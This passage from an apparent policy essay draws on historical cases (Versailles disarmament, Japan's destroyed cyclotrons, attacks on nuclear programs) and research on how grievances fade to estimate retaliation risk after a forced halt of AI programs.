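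The Allies disagreed about what Germany's delays meant. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, believed the German government wanted to comply but could not yet, while the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was acting in bad faith. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. The Germans stopped cooperating, and inspections ceased for almost two years. When the inspectors resumed work in September 1924, they made almost 800 visits in six weeks. Germany had not corrected most of the violations the Allies had listed in 1922, and the inspectors found many new ones.

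In February 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that the Commission would leave once it had satisfactorily completed its task (Hansard, 1926). The Allies dissolved it on 31 January 1927, although they knew that Germany had not fully complied. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, their senior military adviser on German disarmament, announced that it had. Time's *Momentous Transition* said that Foch knew better than anyone that this was untrue, but argued that Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe.

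The Allies withdrew gradually. Their troops left the northern Rhineland a year before the inspectors went, and the rest of the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had the right to continue the inspections but never carried one out.

### Secret training and testing

The German army had begun to evade the limits long before the inspectors left. It turned to the Soviet Union, which was also isolated and wanted German technology. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to hide these dealings even from the German government, although leading ministers knew of them in general terms. In March 1922 the army contracted the aircraft company Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. About 120 fighter pilots trained at an airfield in Lipetsk until 1933. Tank commanders trained near Kazan from 1929, and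 German chemists tested poison gas at another Soviet site. Submarine designers worked through a dummy company in the Netherlands, and shipyards in Spain and Finland built the prototypes.

Germany's secret weapons stocks remained small. In February 1927 the military chiefs told the cabinet that they had about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 machine guns, but enough ammunition for only one day of battle. In 1931 the army had 70 aircraft and ten tanks.

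Burns and Urquidi find that Germany's evasion did not speed up after the inspectors left. They cite the historian Berenice Carroll, who suggests that Germany held back because the limits had become part of German law, many Germans approved of disarmament, foreign spies might detect a violation, and the government did not want to endanger its diplomacy. Burns and Urquidi add that the army had to compete for money, especially after the economic crisis of 1929. They admit that the records are incomplete and that people who break treaties may avoid keeping records. But the army's complaints about its shortages make a large hidden force unlikely.

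An aggrieved country thus mostly kept to a ban for several years after inspections stopped. But the evasion that did occur preserved skills and designs that made it easier to rearm once a government decided to.

### The open repudiation of 1935

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and by the end of the year had decided to triple the army. He kept this secret until the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, had voted to rejoin Germany, because France might have occupied the region if Germany had openly breached the treaty. On 9 March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force. A week later he reintroduced conscription and set a new goal of 550,000 soldiers. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland.

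The British and French governments had known much of this in advance. In the summer of 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office avoided discussing it for months. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the matter to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". The Foreign Office was hoping for a general disarmament agreement and did not want to drive Germany away.

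Some British officials came to think that Germany's complaint about the arms limits had some merit. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, reported in early 1932 that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions" and that keeping such limits forever was shortsighted. In June 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy, including submarines. The ban weakened partly because some of the people responsible for enforcing it agreed with Germany's complaint.

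### Did the treaty cause the next war?

Historians dispute how much the Treaty of Versailles was to blame for German aggression. The economist John Maynard Keynes warned in 1919 that impoverishing Germany would lead to vengeance. In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), A. J. P. Taylor argued that Germans in general had never accepted the settlement, and that Hitler's foreign policy largely continued that of earlier governments. Later historians, including Sally Marks and Margaret MacMillan, thought the treaty was less harsh than its reputation. Marks argued that Germany could have paid the reparations but did not want to. MacMillan concluded that Hitler found the treaty useful for propaganda but did not go to war because of it.

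Burns and Urquidi's view is closer to MacMillan's. They write that the sense of injustice over the arms limits "served as a rationalization for German rearmament", but they also blame the Allies for not keeping their promise of general disarmament.

Election results support the view that the treaty was mainly an issue for politicians to use. In May 1928 the Nazis won under 3% of the vote, even though the arms limits and reparations were in force and foreign troops were still in the Rhineland. In December 1929 they and other nationalists forced a referendum on a law to renounce reparations and the treaty's statement of German war guilt. Fewer than 14% of eligible voters supported it. That figure understates the resentment, since many Germans who disliked the treaty thought the law reckless. But by July 1932 the troops had left, the Allies had just agreed to end reparations, and unemployment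 was widespread, and the Nazis won 37%. Anger at the treaty alone cannot explain why their support grew while its burdens were shrinking. Hitler also wanted to conquer land in eastern Europe, far more than Germany had lost in 1919.

Taylor's supporters can reply that hardly any German politician defended the treaty, so the unemployed were ready to believe a party that blamed it for their troubles. Revenge also influenced how Germany treated France after defeating it in 1940. Hitler made the French sign the armistice in the railway carriage where Germany had signed in 1918. Germany then limited the army of unoccupied France to 100,000 men, the number the Allies had allowed Germany.

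The treaty left a grievance that most Germans did little about in the 1920s, but that a government with other aims could later use. The treaty probably did not make another war likely by itself. Nobody can say how much of the grievance came from the arms limits, because Germans also resented the lost territory, the reparations and the war-guilt clause.

### The destruction of Japan's cyclotrons

A cyclotron uses a large magnet and a rapidly alternating voltage to speed up charged particles as they spiral outward. Physicists use the particles to study atomic nuclei and to make radioactive substances for medicine. Yoshio Nishina and his team at Riken, a research institute in Tokyo, finished the first cyclotron outside the United States in 1937, according to Craddock's *Cyclotrons and FFAGs*. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron at Berkeley, advised them and later helped Nishina with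 a much larger one. Nishina also worked on an atomic bomb for the Japanese army until June 1945, when he declared the project over, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Americans therefore had some reason to suspect his laboratory, although a cyclotron is a research instrument.

The American occupation banned all work on atomic energy. In October 1945 Nishina asked to use a cyclotron for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities agreed, then withdrew their permission after consulting Washington. Low (*Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, 2006) believes this request prompted the destruction of Japan's cyclotrons.

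On 20 November Thomas Smith, an American naval officer who spoke Japanese, visited Kyoto University. The physicist Bunsaku Arakatsu proudly showed him an unfinished cyclotron, and Smith had to tell him that the Americans had orders to destroy it. Four days later army engineers began dismantling the cyclotrons in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto at the same time. Nishina pleaded, "This is ten years of my life", and said the machine had nothing to do with bombs. The engineers dumped his two cyclotrons in Tokyo Bay and the other two in Osaka Bay.

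American scientists protested almost at once. A group at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, called the destruction "wanton and stupid to the point of being a crime against mankind". It compared the destruction to the German army's burning of the university library at Louvain in Belgium, according to the Manawatu Times' *Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged* (1945). Time also quoted the scientists as saying that men who could not tell a research machine from a heavy gun should not hold positions of authority.

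General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, let it be known that he had not made the decision to destroy Japan's cyclotrons. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) reported his headquarters' statement that a higher authority had ordered it. Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, who headed the American atomic bomb project. Groves asked one of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and someone apparently took this to mean that the army should destroy them. The order then went to MacArthur through the office of the secretary of war, Robert Patterson.

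Patterson later admitted it had been a mistake, which Craddock calls "cold comfort" for the scientists at Riken. The State Department also expressed regret, but to Australia, which had wanted Japanese equipment preserved for reparations. In a note of January 1946, printed with Acheson's *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*, the State Department explained that the War Department had issued the order without considering the matter thoroughly. There is no sign that the United States paid for the machines.

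### How research resumed

The ban on nuclear research lasted about six and a half years, until the occupation ended in April 1952, and the peace treaty did not renew it. During the ban, the Americans registered physicists with nuclear knowledge and kept them under surveillance. Japanese scientists could not send mail abroad until May 1948 or import Western scientific books until 1949.

The affair had embarrassed the occupation authorities, and they wanted advisers who understood physics. In January 1946 they brought in two American physicists, Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox. Kelly stayed for four years. He helped Nishina save Riken when the occupation broke up the group of companies attached to it, and helped set up the Science Council of Japan, which represented the country's scientists.

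Lawrence visited Japan in 1951 and asked the occupation authorities to let the Japanese build a cyclotron. They objected that Japan could not afford one. Lawrence persuaded them that it would be fairly cheap because Riken still had a spare magnet from before the war. Riken's successor began building a small cyclotron that year. Nishina had died in January, before the work began. Low says the cyclotron was finished in 1952, and Craddock dates it to 1953. Osaka completed a new machine in 1954 and Kyoto in 1955.

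When Smith visited Arakatsu again in 1949, Arakatsu seemed to him to have forgiven the Americans. Arakatsu's former student Hideki Yukawa had just won the Nobel Prize, which helped make the memory less painful. Smith may have been too hopeful, since he had brought the bad news in 1945 and Arakatsu had good reason to be polite while Americans still governed Japan.

Many Japanese remained angry with the United States, but mainly for reasons other than the ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Soon afterwards, residents of Tanashi, in Tokyo, opposed a new nuclear physics institute because they feared it had links to nearby American bases. The physicists also opposed military work, and so adopted one aim of the American ban as their own policy. The Science Council declared that nuclear research should be open, democratic and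 independent.

### Which differences mattered

West Germany after 1945 is a useful third case. The victors again restricted its arms and nuclear research, this time until 1955, but it did not seek revenge, even though it was mostly the same nation that had rearmed in the 1930s.

| | Germany after 1919 | Japan after 1945 | West Germany after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | The Rhineland until 1930, the Ruhr from 1923 to 1925 | The whole country until 1952 | The whole country until 1955 |
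| Money | Paid reparations but borrowed abroad | About $2 billion in American aid | American aid, including the Marshall Plan |
| Alliance with the victors | None | Security treaty with the United States | Membership of NATO |
| Government | New republic, but the old officers led the army | New constitution, army abolished | New constitution, no army until 1955 |
| Admission of error | No official one, though British officials doubted the terms | Mistake admitted over the cyclotrons | None over the research ban |

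The evidence that full occupation prevents evasion is fairly strong. After 1919 German officials and officers ran the sites inspectors visited, so they could hide weapons and delay visits. A 1944 study quoted in TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* concluded that only "a complete and prolonged military occupation" could have overcome the concealment. In Japan the occupiers controlled the whole country, and no Japanese army remained to pay for secret research. But occupation does not explain the good relations that followed, since people usually resent foreign troops, as the residents of Tanashi did.

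An alliance against the Soviet Union gave the United States and its former enemies a reason to reconcile. The United States wanted a stronger Japan and West Germany, and both countries wanted American protection. Germany in the 1920s shared no enemy with France and Britain, and the Soviet Union helped it evade the ban. The alliance also makes Japan a weaker precedent for a handover. Japan could again do nuclear research, but the United States kept its military power there, and some 200,000 American troops stayed after 1952.

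Economic aid came together with the alliance, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Germany received American loans after a settlement on reparations in 1924, and for the next few years it got on better with its former enemies and its voters rejected extremists. Both changes reversed after the loans stopped. This suggests that prosperity can ease a grievance but does not remove it. The *Agreement by the Allied and Associated Powers* (U.S. Department of State, 1927) set aside part of Germany's reparations to pay for the Allied armies of occupation.

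A change of government was not enough to keep Germany from rearming. The German republic was new in 1919, but its opponents blamed it for signing the treaty, and the old officers kept control of the army. In Japan, abolishing the army removed the institution with the most reason to break the ban. Japan and Germany had also lost more completely in 1945 than Germany had in 1918. The First World War ended before foreign armies had reached most of Germany, so many Germans believed the myth that politicians at home had betrayed an undefeated army. A state that lost only its AI projects would be closer to Germany in 1919 than to Japan in 1945.

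Admission of error has the weakest support as a cause. West Germany made peace with its former enemies without such an admission from them, and British doubts about Versailles did more to embolden Hitler than to satisfy him. In Japan, the United States admitted only that it should not have destroyed the cyclotrons, and kept the research ban in place. An apology with practical help may still have mattered to the physicists. Kelly and Lawrence gave them access to colleagues, money and eventually new machines, and the Oak Ridge protest let them blame army officers rather than American science. Opinion surveys are a better guide to the Japanese public's views than the memories of a few physicists.

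### Lost work and saved careers

Most of the leading Japanese physicists lost their machines but stayed in physics. Seishi Kikuchi, whose cyclotron at Osaka the army had destroyed, worked at Cornell University between 1950 and 1952, hosted by Robert Wilson, who had led experimental physics at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs. Kikuchi then became the first director of the institute at Tanashi, which completed a larger cyclotron in 1957. Ryokichi Sagane, who had worked in Nishina's laboratory, spent more than five years in the United States, where Lawrence invited him to Berkeley and supported him from a small private fund. The theorist Sin-itiro Tomonaga, who did not need a cyclotron, shared the Nobel Prize in 1965 for work he had begun during the war.

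Nishina's colleagues in Japan had something to lose by holding a grudge. But Iraqi scientists recalled that the bombing of Osirak made them willing to work on a weapon, and their government wanted one. German officers after 1919 were in a similar position to the Iraqis. The Treaty of Versailles allowed the army only 4,000 officers, and thousands more lost their profession. Some joined private armed groups, and retired naval officers helped to build submarines abroad. The German army could offer such men a return to their old work, while no Japanese institution could have offered Nishina's colleagues a secret bomb project.

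That difference makes it hard to attribute the physicists' calm to their continued careers alone. They also needed American permission to travel and build, so they had reason to keep complaints to themselves. The surviving accounts come mostly from the most successful physicists and include little about students and technicians who may have left the field. Keeping their careers probably did more to speed the recovery of Japanese physics than to keep Japan from retaliating, since even very bitter physicists could have done the United States little harm without a government willing to use them.

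## How quickly grievances fade

In the formula for expected retaliation, *g* is the share of a halted party's grievance that remains at a given time. Researchers have measured several things close to it. Personal ill will and public attention both fall quickly at first and then much more slowly, while some effects of wars last for generations. None of these studies follows one grievance from beginning to end. Those that track people from soon after an offense last only months, and those of old wars mostly measure what is left at a single date.

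### How people forgive

*On the Form and Function of Forgiving* (McCullough, Luna and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies that tested which mathematical curve best describes how ill will declines. The first followed 372 students at two American universities who had recently been hurt by a partner, friend or relative. Up to 21 times over as many as 100 days, the students answered the same 18 questions about whether they wanted revenge, wanted to avoid the offender, or still wished the offender well. The second study followed 125 students in the same way, and 62 of them answered again about three months later.

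The researchers compared several curves. An exponential curve loses the same fraction of what is left in every equal period, while a power curve loses a smaller and smaller fraction as time passes. A logarithmic curve fitted better than either in both studies:

*G*(*t*) = *a* − *b* × ln(*t*)

Here *G* is the ill-will score, *t* is the number of days since the offense, *a* is the score after one day, and *b* sets how quickly people forgive. In the first study *a* was about 61 and *b* about 4.5, so the typical score fell by 20 points in the first 91 days. With that drop, the odds of choosing a hostile answer over the next milder one fell about sevenfold.

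The score would fall by another 20 points only after 91² days, or about 23 years, because the logarithm of 91² is twice the logarithm of 91. A third drop of the same size would take some 2,000 years. The curve should not be extended very far, since the longest follow-up in either study was less than six months.

The slowing is better supported than the exact formula. A quadratic curve, which can fall and then rise again, fitted the data even better. McCullough and colleagues rejected it because it implies that ill will eventually grows without limit, and they blamed its good fit on having questioned the students too often in the first weeks. Two earlier studies, with 73 and 89 students, had found that a straight line was good enough. The offenses, mostly insults, neglect, infidelity and breakups, were also mild compared with the loss of a career or a colleague's death.

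If ill will fades more slowly as it ages, an old grievance will outlast a new one that is equally strong today. A government that still resents a halt after 20 years is therefore likely to resent it for many more years, whereas equal resentment after one year may soon pass.

The questionnaire also suggests that the wish for revenge fades well before distrust does. Only very unforgiving students agreed that they wished something bad would happen to the offender, but even slightly unforgiving students said they did not trust him or her. About 5% of the students became less forgiving over time, so an actor whose intervention has many victims should expect some of them to do the same.

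### How long the public pays attention

Public memory has a similar shape. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) distinguishes communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking to each other, from cultural memory, which passes to later generations in other ways, such as through written records. It describes a model that adds the two together:

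*S*(*t*) = *C*₁*e*^(−*αt*) + *C*₂*e*^(−*βt*)

*S* is the attention something receives *t* years after it appears. The first term falls quickly as people stop talking about it, and the second falls slowly. This sum fits yearly data on citations of scientific papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, movies and athletes' biographies, better than a single exponential curve. Conversation dominated for about 5.6 years for songs and for 20 to 30 years for the athletes. The data for songs, movies and athletes compare older and newer examples at one date rather than following each one over time.

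*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracks daily mentions of 2,362 public figures for 400 days after their deaths. The extra attention in the news fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−1.34), where *t* is the time since death, down to a constant level. After a month, it made up only about a quarter of all mentions, and the rest reflected fame the person had already built up in life.

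These curves track what people look up or mention, which is a poor measure of anger. A country could remember a forced halt for a century without wanting revenge, and a ministry could pursue a claim the public had forgotten. The curves are also averages. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020), which applies the same kind of model to inventors and physicists, treats the fate of any single item as random, so nobody can predict when people will remember it again.

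### War damage decades later

Japan's invasion of China from 1937 to 1945 was more than half a century old when Che, Du and colleagues (2015), in *Once an Enemy, Forever an Enemy*, looked for its effects in trade and investment records from 2001. They had casualty figures for 28 Chinese regions, as a share of each region's population before the war. For each region, they compared Japan's trade and investment with those of other countries, and then asked whether Japan did relatively worse where more civilians had been hurt. In simplified form, their equation is

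*y* = region + country + *γ* × distance + *β* × (casualties × Japan)

The outcome *y* is, for example, the logarithm of a country's investment in a region. The first two terms account for regions that attract investors from every country and for countries that invest in every region. "Japan" equals one for Japan and zero for every other country, so *β* measures how much wartime casualties changed Japan's results in particular.

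A region with a casualty rate one percentage point lower received 23.3% more investment from Japanese companies in 2001 and imported 14.7% more from Japan. Exports to Japan hardly differed. Resentment might explain this contrast, since people who avoid Japanese goods may still be willing to sell to Japan. In a 2006 opinion survey, people in the regions that had suffered more also reported less trust in the Japanese.

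The method cannot remove every difference specific to Japan. The heaviest casualties were in a band of central provinces running from Shanxi to Guangxi. If Japanese companies preferred the coast more strongly than other foreign companies did, for reasons the distance term does not capture, that preference would look like a legacy of the war. *Impact of Historical Conflict on FDI Location and Performance* (Gao and Wong, 2018) also found that casualties deterred investment, based on 8,646 Japanese investments. This strengthens the finding but does not fully answer the objection, because the study covers the same war and the same pattern of casualties.

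A single year's data also cannot show how fast the effect had been shrinking, or whether it had shrunk at all. Che and colleagues cite an estimate that the former border between the Union and the Confederacy still reduced trade between American states by about 13% some 150 years after the Civil War. States on either side of that border differ in many other ways, so resentment may explain little of the reduction.

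*The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations* (Lupu and Peisakhin, 2017) reports a late 2014 survey of three generations of Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority that the Soviet government deported to Central Asia in May 1944. Between 20% and 46% of the deportees died on the way or within a year. The survey covered 300 survivors, 600 of their children and 1,004 of their grandchildren. Every family had been deported, but grandchildren whose families had lost more relatives identified more strongly as victims and were more likely to see Russia as a threat.

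The difference between these families was still there after seventy years. But Russia had annexed Crimea only months before the interviews, and this may have revived old fears, especially in the families that had lost most. The survey shows the effect of each additional death, but not how much of the original anger survived. The grandchildren also acted on their views peacefully, by turning out to vote against the annexation and against Russia's ruling party.

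### Opinion in Japan and Vietnam

Surveys in Vietnam suggest that grievances can fade within a few decades. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 76% of Vietnamese had a favorable view of the United States, less than 40 years after the end of the Vietnam War, which killed more than a million Vietnamese. The youngest adults were the most favorable, but more than six in ten people over 50, who were old enough to remember the war, also had a favorable view. By 2017 the overall figure had risen to 84%.

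In 2015, Pew found that 79% of people in Japan thought the atomic bombings of 1945 were unjustified, yet 68% had a favorable view of the United States. A grievance, as defined here, combines a belief that one was wronged with a wish for redress or revenge. In Japan, the belief had evidently lasted much better than the wish.

Recent politics affected these opinions more than the war did. In Japan, favorable views of the United States fell from 72% to 57% between 2016 and 2017, when Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama as president. The surveys also began too long after each war to show how quickly opinion had recovered. People in one-party Vietnam may hesitate to criticize a country that their government is courting, and because Vietnam won its war, they may also have less reason to want revenge.

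### Humiliated states

The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that humiliated states are more likely to turn aggressive to restore their image in their own eyes and those of others. Humiliation here means a loss of status that people regard as undeserved. A forced halt could well humiliate a state, particularly one that thought itself a leader in AI.

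In a review of Barnhart's book, Deborah Larson writes that Barnhart found defeated states were 42% more likely than others to start a conflict in the ten years after the defeat (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022, *Roundtable XXIII-48*). That is a relative increase, so a state with a 10% chance of starting a conflict would have about a 14% chance after a defeat. Many of these conflicts were only threats or displays of force.

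Another reviewer, Michael Masterson, instead says the conflicts came after a lag of 10 or 20 years, because a humiliated state first has to recover its strength. This matters for a handover because, if he is right, a quiet first decade would be weak evidence of forgiveness. The chance that a party with its full grievance is able and willing to act, *a*, could rise while *g* was falling.

Larson reports that after 20 years, defeated great powers were more likely to target states that had taken no part in the original conflict, whereas defeated minor powers were more likely to seek revenge on the victor. Ten years after losing a war to Prussia and its German allies in 1871, France took control of Tunisia. The German chancellor had encouraged this to distract France from revenge.

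Barnhart (2021), in *The Consequences of Defeat*, found that recently defeated states were more aggressive than states that had won, drawn or not fought, and that they targeted both the victor and third parties. But Masterson points out that defeat is only an indirect measure of humiliation. A lost war also changes a country's economy, politics and army, and any of these changes could lead to another conflict.

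Barnhart also ran experiments in which some Americans read short accounts of setbacks to their country's status. They supported more aggressive policies than those who did not read the accounts, and anger explained more of the difference than humiliation did. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they measured reactions within minutes and don't show how long those reactions last.

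### Why the shape of the curve matters

Two simple curves show how much depends on the way a grievance fades. The first is exponential with a half-life of ten years, so half of what remains disappears every decade. The second is a power curve:

Exponential: *g*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/10)

Power: *g*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)^(−1/2)

| Years since the halt | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 50% |
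| 10 | 50% | 30% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |

Both curves are illustrative, since nobody has fitted either to a halted technology program and the ten-year half-life is arbitrary. A logarithmic curve fit the forgiveness data better than either, though it slows over time as the power curve does.

The two curves cross after about 23 years. An actor that hands over power before then faces less grievance on the power curve than on the exponential one, and after that the order reverses. On the exponential curve, grievance halves every decade. On the power curve, the first halving takes 3 years, the second another 12, and the third another 48, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early, and an actor that stays in power longer may gain very little by it.

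Adding up the danger over many years makes the gap even wider. Suppose an actor steps down 30 years after the halt and faces the remaining grievance for the next 70 years. The total over those 70 years equals 1.8 years of grievance at full strength on the exponential curve and 9 years on the power curve, five times as much.

Total grievance against the actor can fade more and more slowly even if each party's grievance fades exponentially, because some parties forget faster than others. If half of the total has a half-life of 5 years and the other half has a half-life of 50, the total falls by half in about 13 years but takes another 37 to halve again. By then, nearly all of it belongs to the slow group. An average rate of decline measured in the first few years would therefore greatly understate the long-term danger, and the actor would do better to find out which parties are slow to forgive.

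### What revives a grievance

Both curves fall smoothly, but real grievances can rise again. *Memory Remains* (2016) examines this in Wikipedia readers' interest in aircraft accidents. After a new crash, people looked up earlier ones, and the older crashes together gained even more attention than the new one received. The memory of a crash effectively lasted about 45 years. In the model, the attention that flows to an old event is a product:

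attention to the new event × earlier attention to the old event × strength of the connection

Because the terms multiply, a new event revives little of an old grievance if people have forgotten the original event or see no connection between the two. A grievance over a halt that was front-page news around the world would be easy to revive, and a later quarrel over chips or computing would have an obvious connection to the halt.

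A new dispute can also lead people to act on old memories. *Japanese‐brand auto sales in China under the shadow of oppositional sentiments* examines car sales after a political dispute between China and Japan. Sales of Japanese brands stayed lower for more than a year in cities that had historical battles, patriotic education sites or protests. Some of the decline may reflect buyers' fear that protesters would damage a Japanese car, rather than hostility.

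The same study links the lost sales to commemoration and schooling, but it is hard to say how much those contribute. Museums about a war tend to be built where the fighting was worst, and people there may have stronger memories anyway. The Crimean Tatars show that a grievance can survive without official schooling. Soviet governments suppressed the subject of the deportation, but Lupu and Peisakhin found that families passed on a sense of being victims, sometimes by talking directly about what had happened.

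Politicians can give an old injury a new meaning. China now dates its "century of humiliation" from 1839, when its first opium war with Britain began. But Masterson notes in Rathbun and colleagues that the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, when Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands for economic and political control. A new injury from one country drew attention to older ones inflicted by others. In a more extreme example from Larson, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 1989 invoked his nation's defeat at Kosovo 600 years earlier, a story all his listeners knew.

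How long a revived grievance lasts depends on whether it fades like a new one or an old one. On the power curve, a grievance revived after 30 years would lose half its renewed strength in 3 years if it faded like a new one, but would take 93 years if it kept fading at the pace it had reached before the revival. The car sales data cover too short a period to show which is right.

### What makes a grievance fade faster

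The students who still saw value in their relationship with the offender forgave faster, even after McCullough and colleagues controlled for how painful and deliberate the offense seemed. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in how fast they forgave. Students forgave more slowly if they thought the offender had acted on purpose or was to blame. A forced halt is always deliberate, so a halting actor could not convincingly call it an accident unless it had kept its part secret.

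The evidence on apologies is mixed. In the first study, students forgave faster if the offender had apologized or made amends, but the second study did not confirm this. Its estimated effect was nearly as large, but its sample was only a third of the size, so chance could explain why the result was not confirmed. McCullough and colleagues suggest that an apology may work best soon after the offense, before ill will becomes entrenched, but they did not test this. They also asked about apologies and amends in a single question, so the results don't establish whether money alone would help. Even if compensation does not reduce anger, it can still settle legal claims.

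Trade gives both sides something to lose, which may be the closest that countries come to a valued relationship. Vietnam and the United States restored diplomatic relations in 1995, and the United States has since become Vietnam's largest export market. It is hard to tell whether trade reduced resentment or grew because resentment had faded, since the Chinese evidence suggests that resentment also reduces trade. A shared enemy may also have helped. In Pew's 2014 survey, about three-quarters of Vietnamese named China as the greatest threat to their country.

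Help in a disaster can improve opinion quickly, though not for long. In Japan, favorable views of the United States rose from 66% in 2010 to 85% in 2011, after American forces helped with relief from that March's earthquake and tsunami. By 2013 the figure was 69%. If an actor relied on a single generous gesture before the handover, the gratitude might fade before the grievance did.

A grievance weakens in a new generation only if the older one lets it. Young Vietnamese grew up under a government that wanted American trade and investment, and they liked the United States more than their parents did. Crimean Tatar families still talked about their dead, and their children later saw Russia take over Crimea, from which Moscow had deported their grandparents. The descendants of people who lost their AI laboratories would have less to mourn than either group, but a government that wanted its AI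 program back would have a strong reason to remind them of the loss.

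## What the cases share, and what they imply for halted AI programs

In the ten cases compared here, only two states answered a halt with force within two years. Iran did so three times, and the United States backed an invasion of Cuba soon after Cuba seized American companies. Most of the other victims complained, sued or rebuilt, but most of them were much weaker than their attackers. A worldwide halt of AI projects, by contrast, would anger nuclear powers, and the halting actor would later give up its advantage over them.

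### The cases side by side

The table leaves out diplomatic complaints and rebuilding because neither causes the halting actor much direct harm. Several of the responses had mixed motives, especially Iraq's missiles, Germany's war and the American measures against Cuba.

| Case | Method | Deaths | Responsibility admitted | Means left to the victim | Delay before first retaliation | Form | What remains |
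|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Bombing | 4 to 11 | Next day | Army tied down by a war with Iran | 9½ years | Missiles | Unpaid compensation claim |
| Syria, 2007 | Bombing | 10 to about 36 | After 10½ years | Weak army, small rockets | None known | None known | Little |
| Iran, 2008 to 2012 | Computer worm, assassinations | 4 | Never officially | Hackers, agents abroad | 18 months after the discovery of Stuxnet | Cyberattacks, bombs aimed at diplomats | Overtaken by later attacks |
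| Iran, 2025 | Bombing | About 1,000 | At once | Missiles, drones | Same day | Missiles and drones | Inspectors still shut out |
| Iran, 2026 | Bombing, killing of the leader | More than 3,000 | At once | Missiles, drones, position on a strait | Same day | Attacks on Israel, American bases and Gulf states | The war continues |
| Al-Shifa factory, 1998 | Missiles | 1 | At once | Lawyers | 6 months | Lawsuits | Nothing enforceable |
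| American firms in Cuba, 1959 to 1961 | Seizure | None known | Openly | A powerful home government | Days after the refinery seizures | Embargo, invasion, later lawsuits | Claims worth billions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Blacklisting | None | Openly | A working business | 10 days | Lawsuits | Undecided |
| Germany, from 1920 | Imposed ban | None from the ban | Openly | Small army, secret training | Almost 20 years | War | Nothing visible |
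| Japan, 1945 | Destroyed machines, imposed ban | None from the ban | Openly | No army | None known | None known | Little |

How soon a victim retaliated depended mostly on what it had ready. Iran fired missiles the same day Israel attacked it in 2025, and Anthropic's lawyers needed ten days to file suit. After Stuxnet, Iran may have had to train hackers first, and in 1981 Iraq had no missile that could reach Tel Aviv.

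The number of deaths is a weaker explanation for retaliation. The raid on Syria's reactor killed at least ten people and provoked no known attack, while the killing of four men in Tehran led to bombs aimed at Israeli diplomats. Iran had agents abroad who could plant bombs, so its ability to retaliate may also explain this difference.

Cuba is the only case in which the victims' home government was far stronger than the halting actor, so it may be the best guide to the years after a handover. The United States cut its purchases of Cuban sugar within days of the refinery seizures in 1960, banned most exports to Cuba that October, and backed the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. Besides responding to the loss of property, it wanted to remove a government that was moving toward the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had approved the first plans to do so in March 1960, before Cuba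 took the refineries. Still, the embargo has lasted more than 60 years, which suggests that a strong state can keep up a punishment for decades if doing so does it little harm.

### Attacks on nuclear programs since 1941

States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007. That is a larger sample than the table offers, but most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* classifies only two as "bolt from the blue" raids, those on Osirak and al-Kibar. The others include Allied raids on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s. Such wartime cases are weak evidence about retaliation, because the victim was already fighting back for other reasons.

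The American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 are slightly more useful, because they show that victims that cannot hurt the attacker can still make their programs harder to monitor. Iraq could do little to either country, but it kept UN inspectors out for almost four years. Iran responded to the 2025 bombing in the same way.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps analyzed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to target a program if they had fought its owner before, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. A 2020 reanalysis reproduced their estimate for past fighting. Old enemies might have clashed again even without a strike, so later clashes between them are weak evidence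 of revenge.

Several canceled attacks support the view that states strike mainly where they expect a weak response. If so, the record leaves out the cases most likely to have provoked a fierce one. American officials decided against bombing China's nuclear sites in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would possibly, perhaps likely, have led to war.

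In their statistical analysis, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states, which would accept serious consequences to stop a program they considered threatening enough. This counts against the idea that attackers carefully avoid dangerous victims. But the data include attacks that states considered and then dropped, so fear of retaliation may still affect which plans go ahead.

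Attackers may also end up with weak victims without choosing them for that reason. *Unfair fights* (Schub, 2017) finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a state that is weak but rising. A weak rival's program is fairly easy to stop, and the rival has little to retaliate with. Either explanation makes the historical record a poor guide to a halt whose targets included China or the United States.

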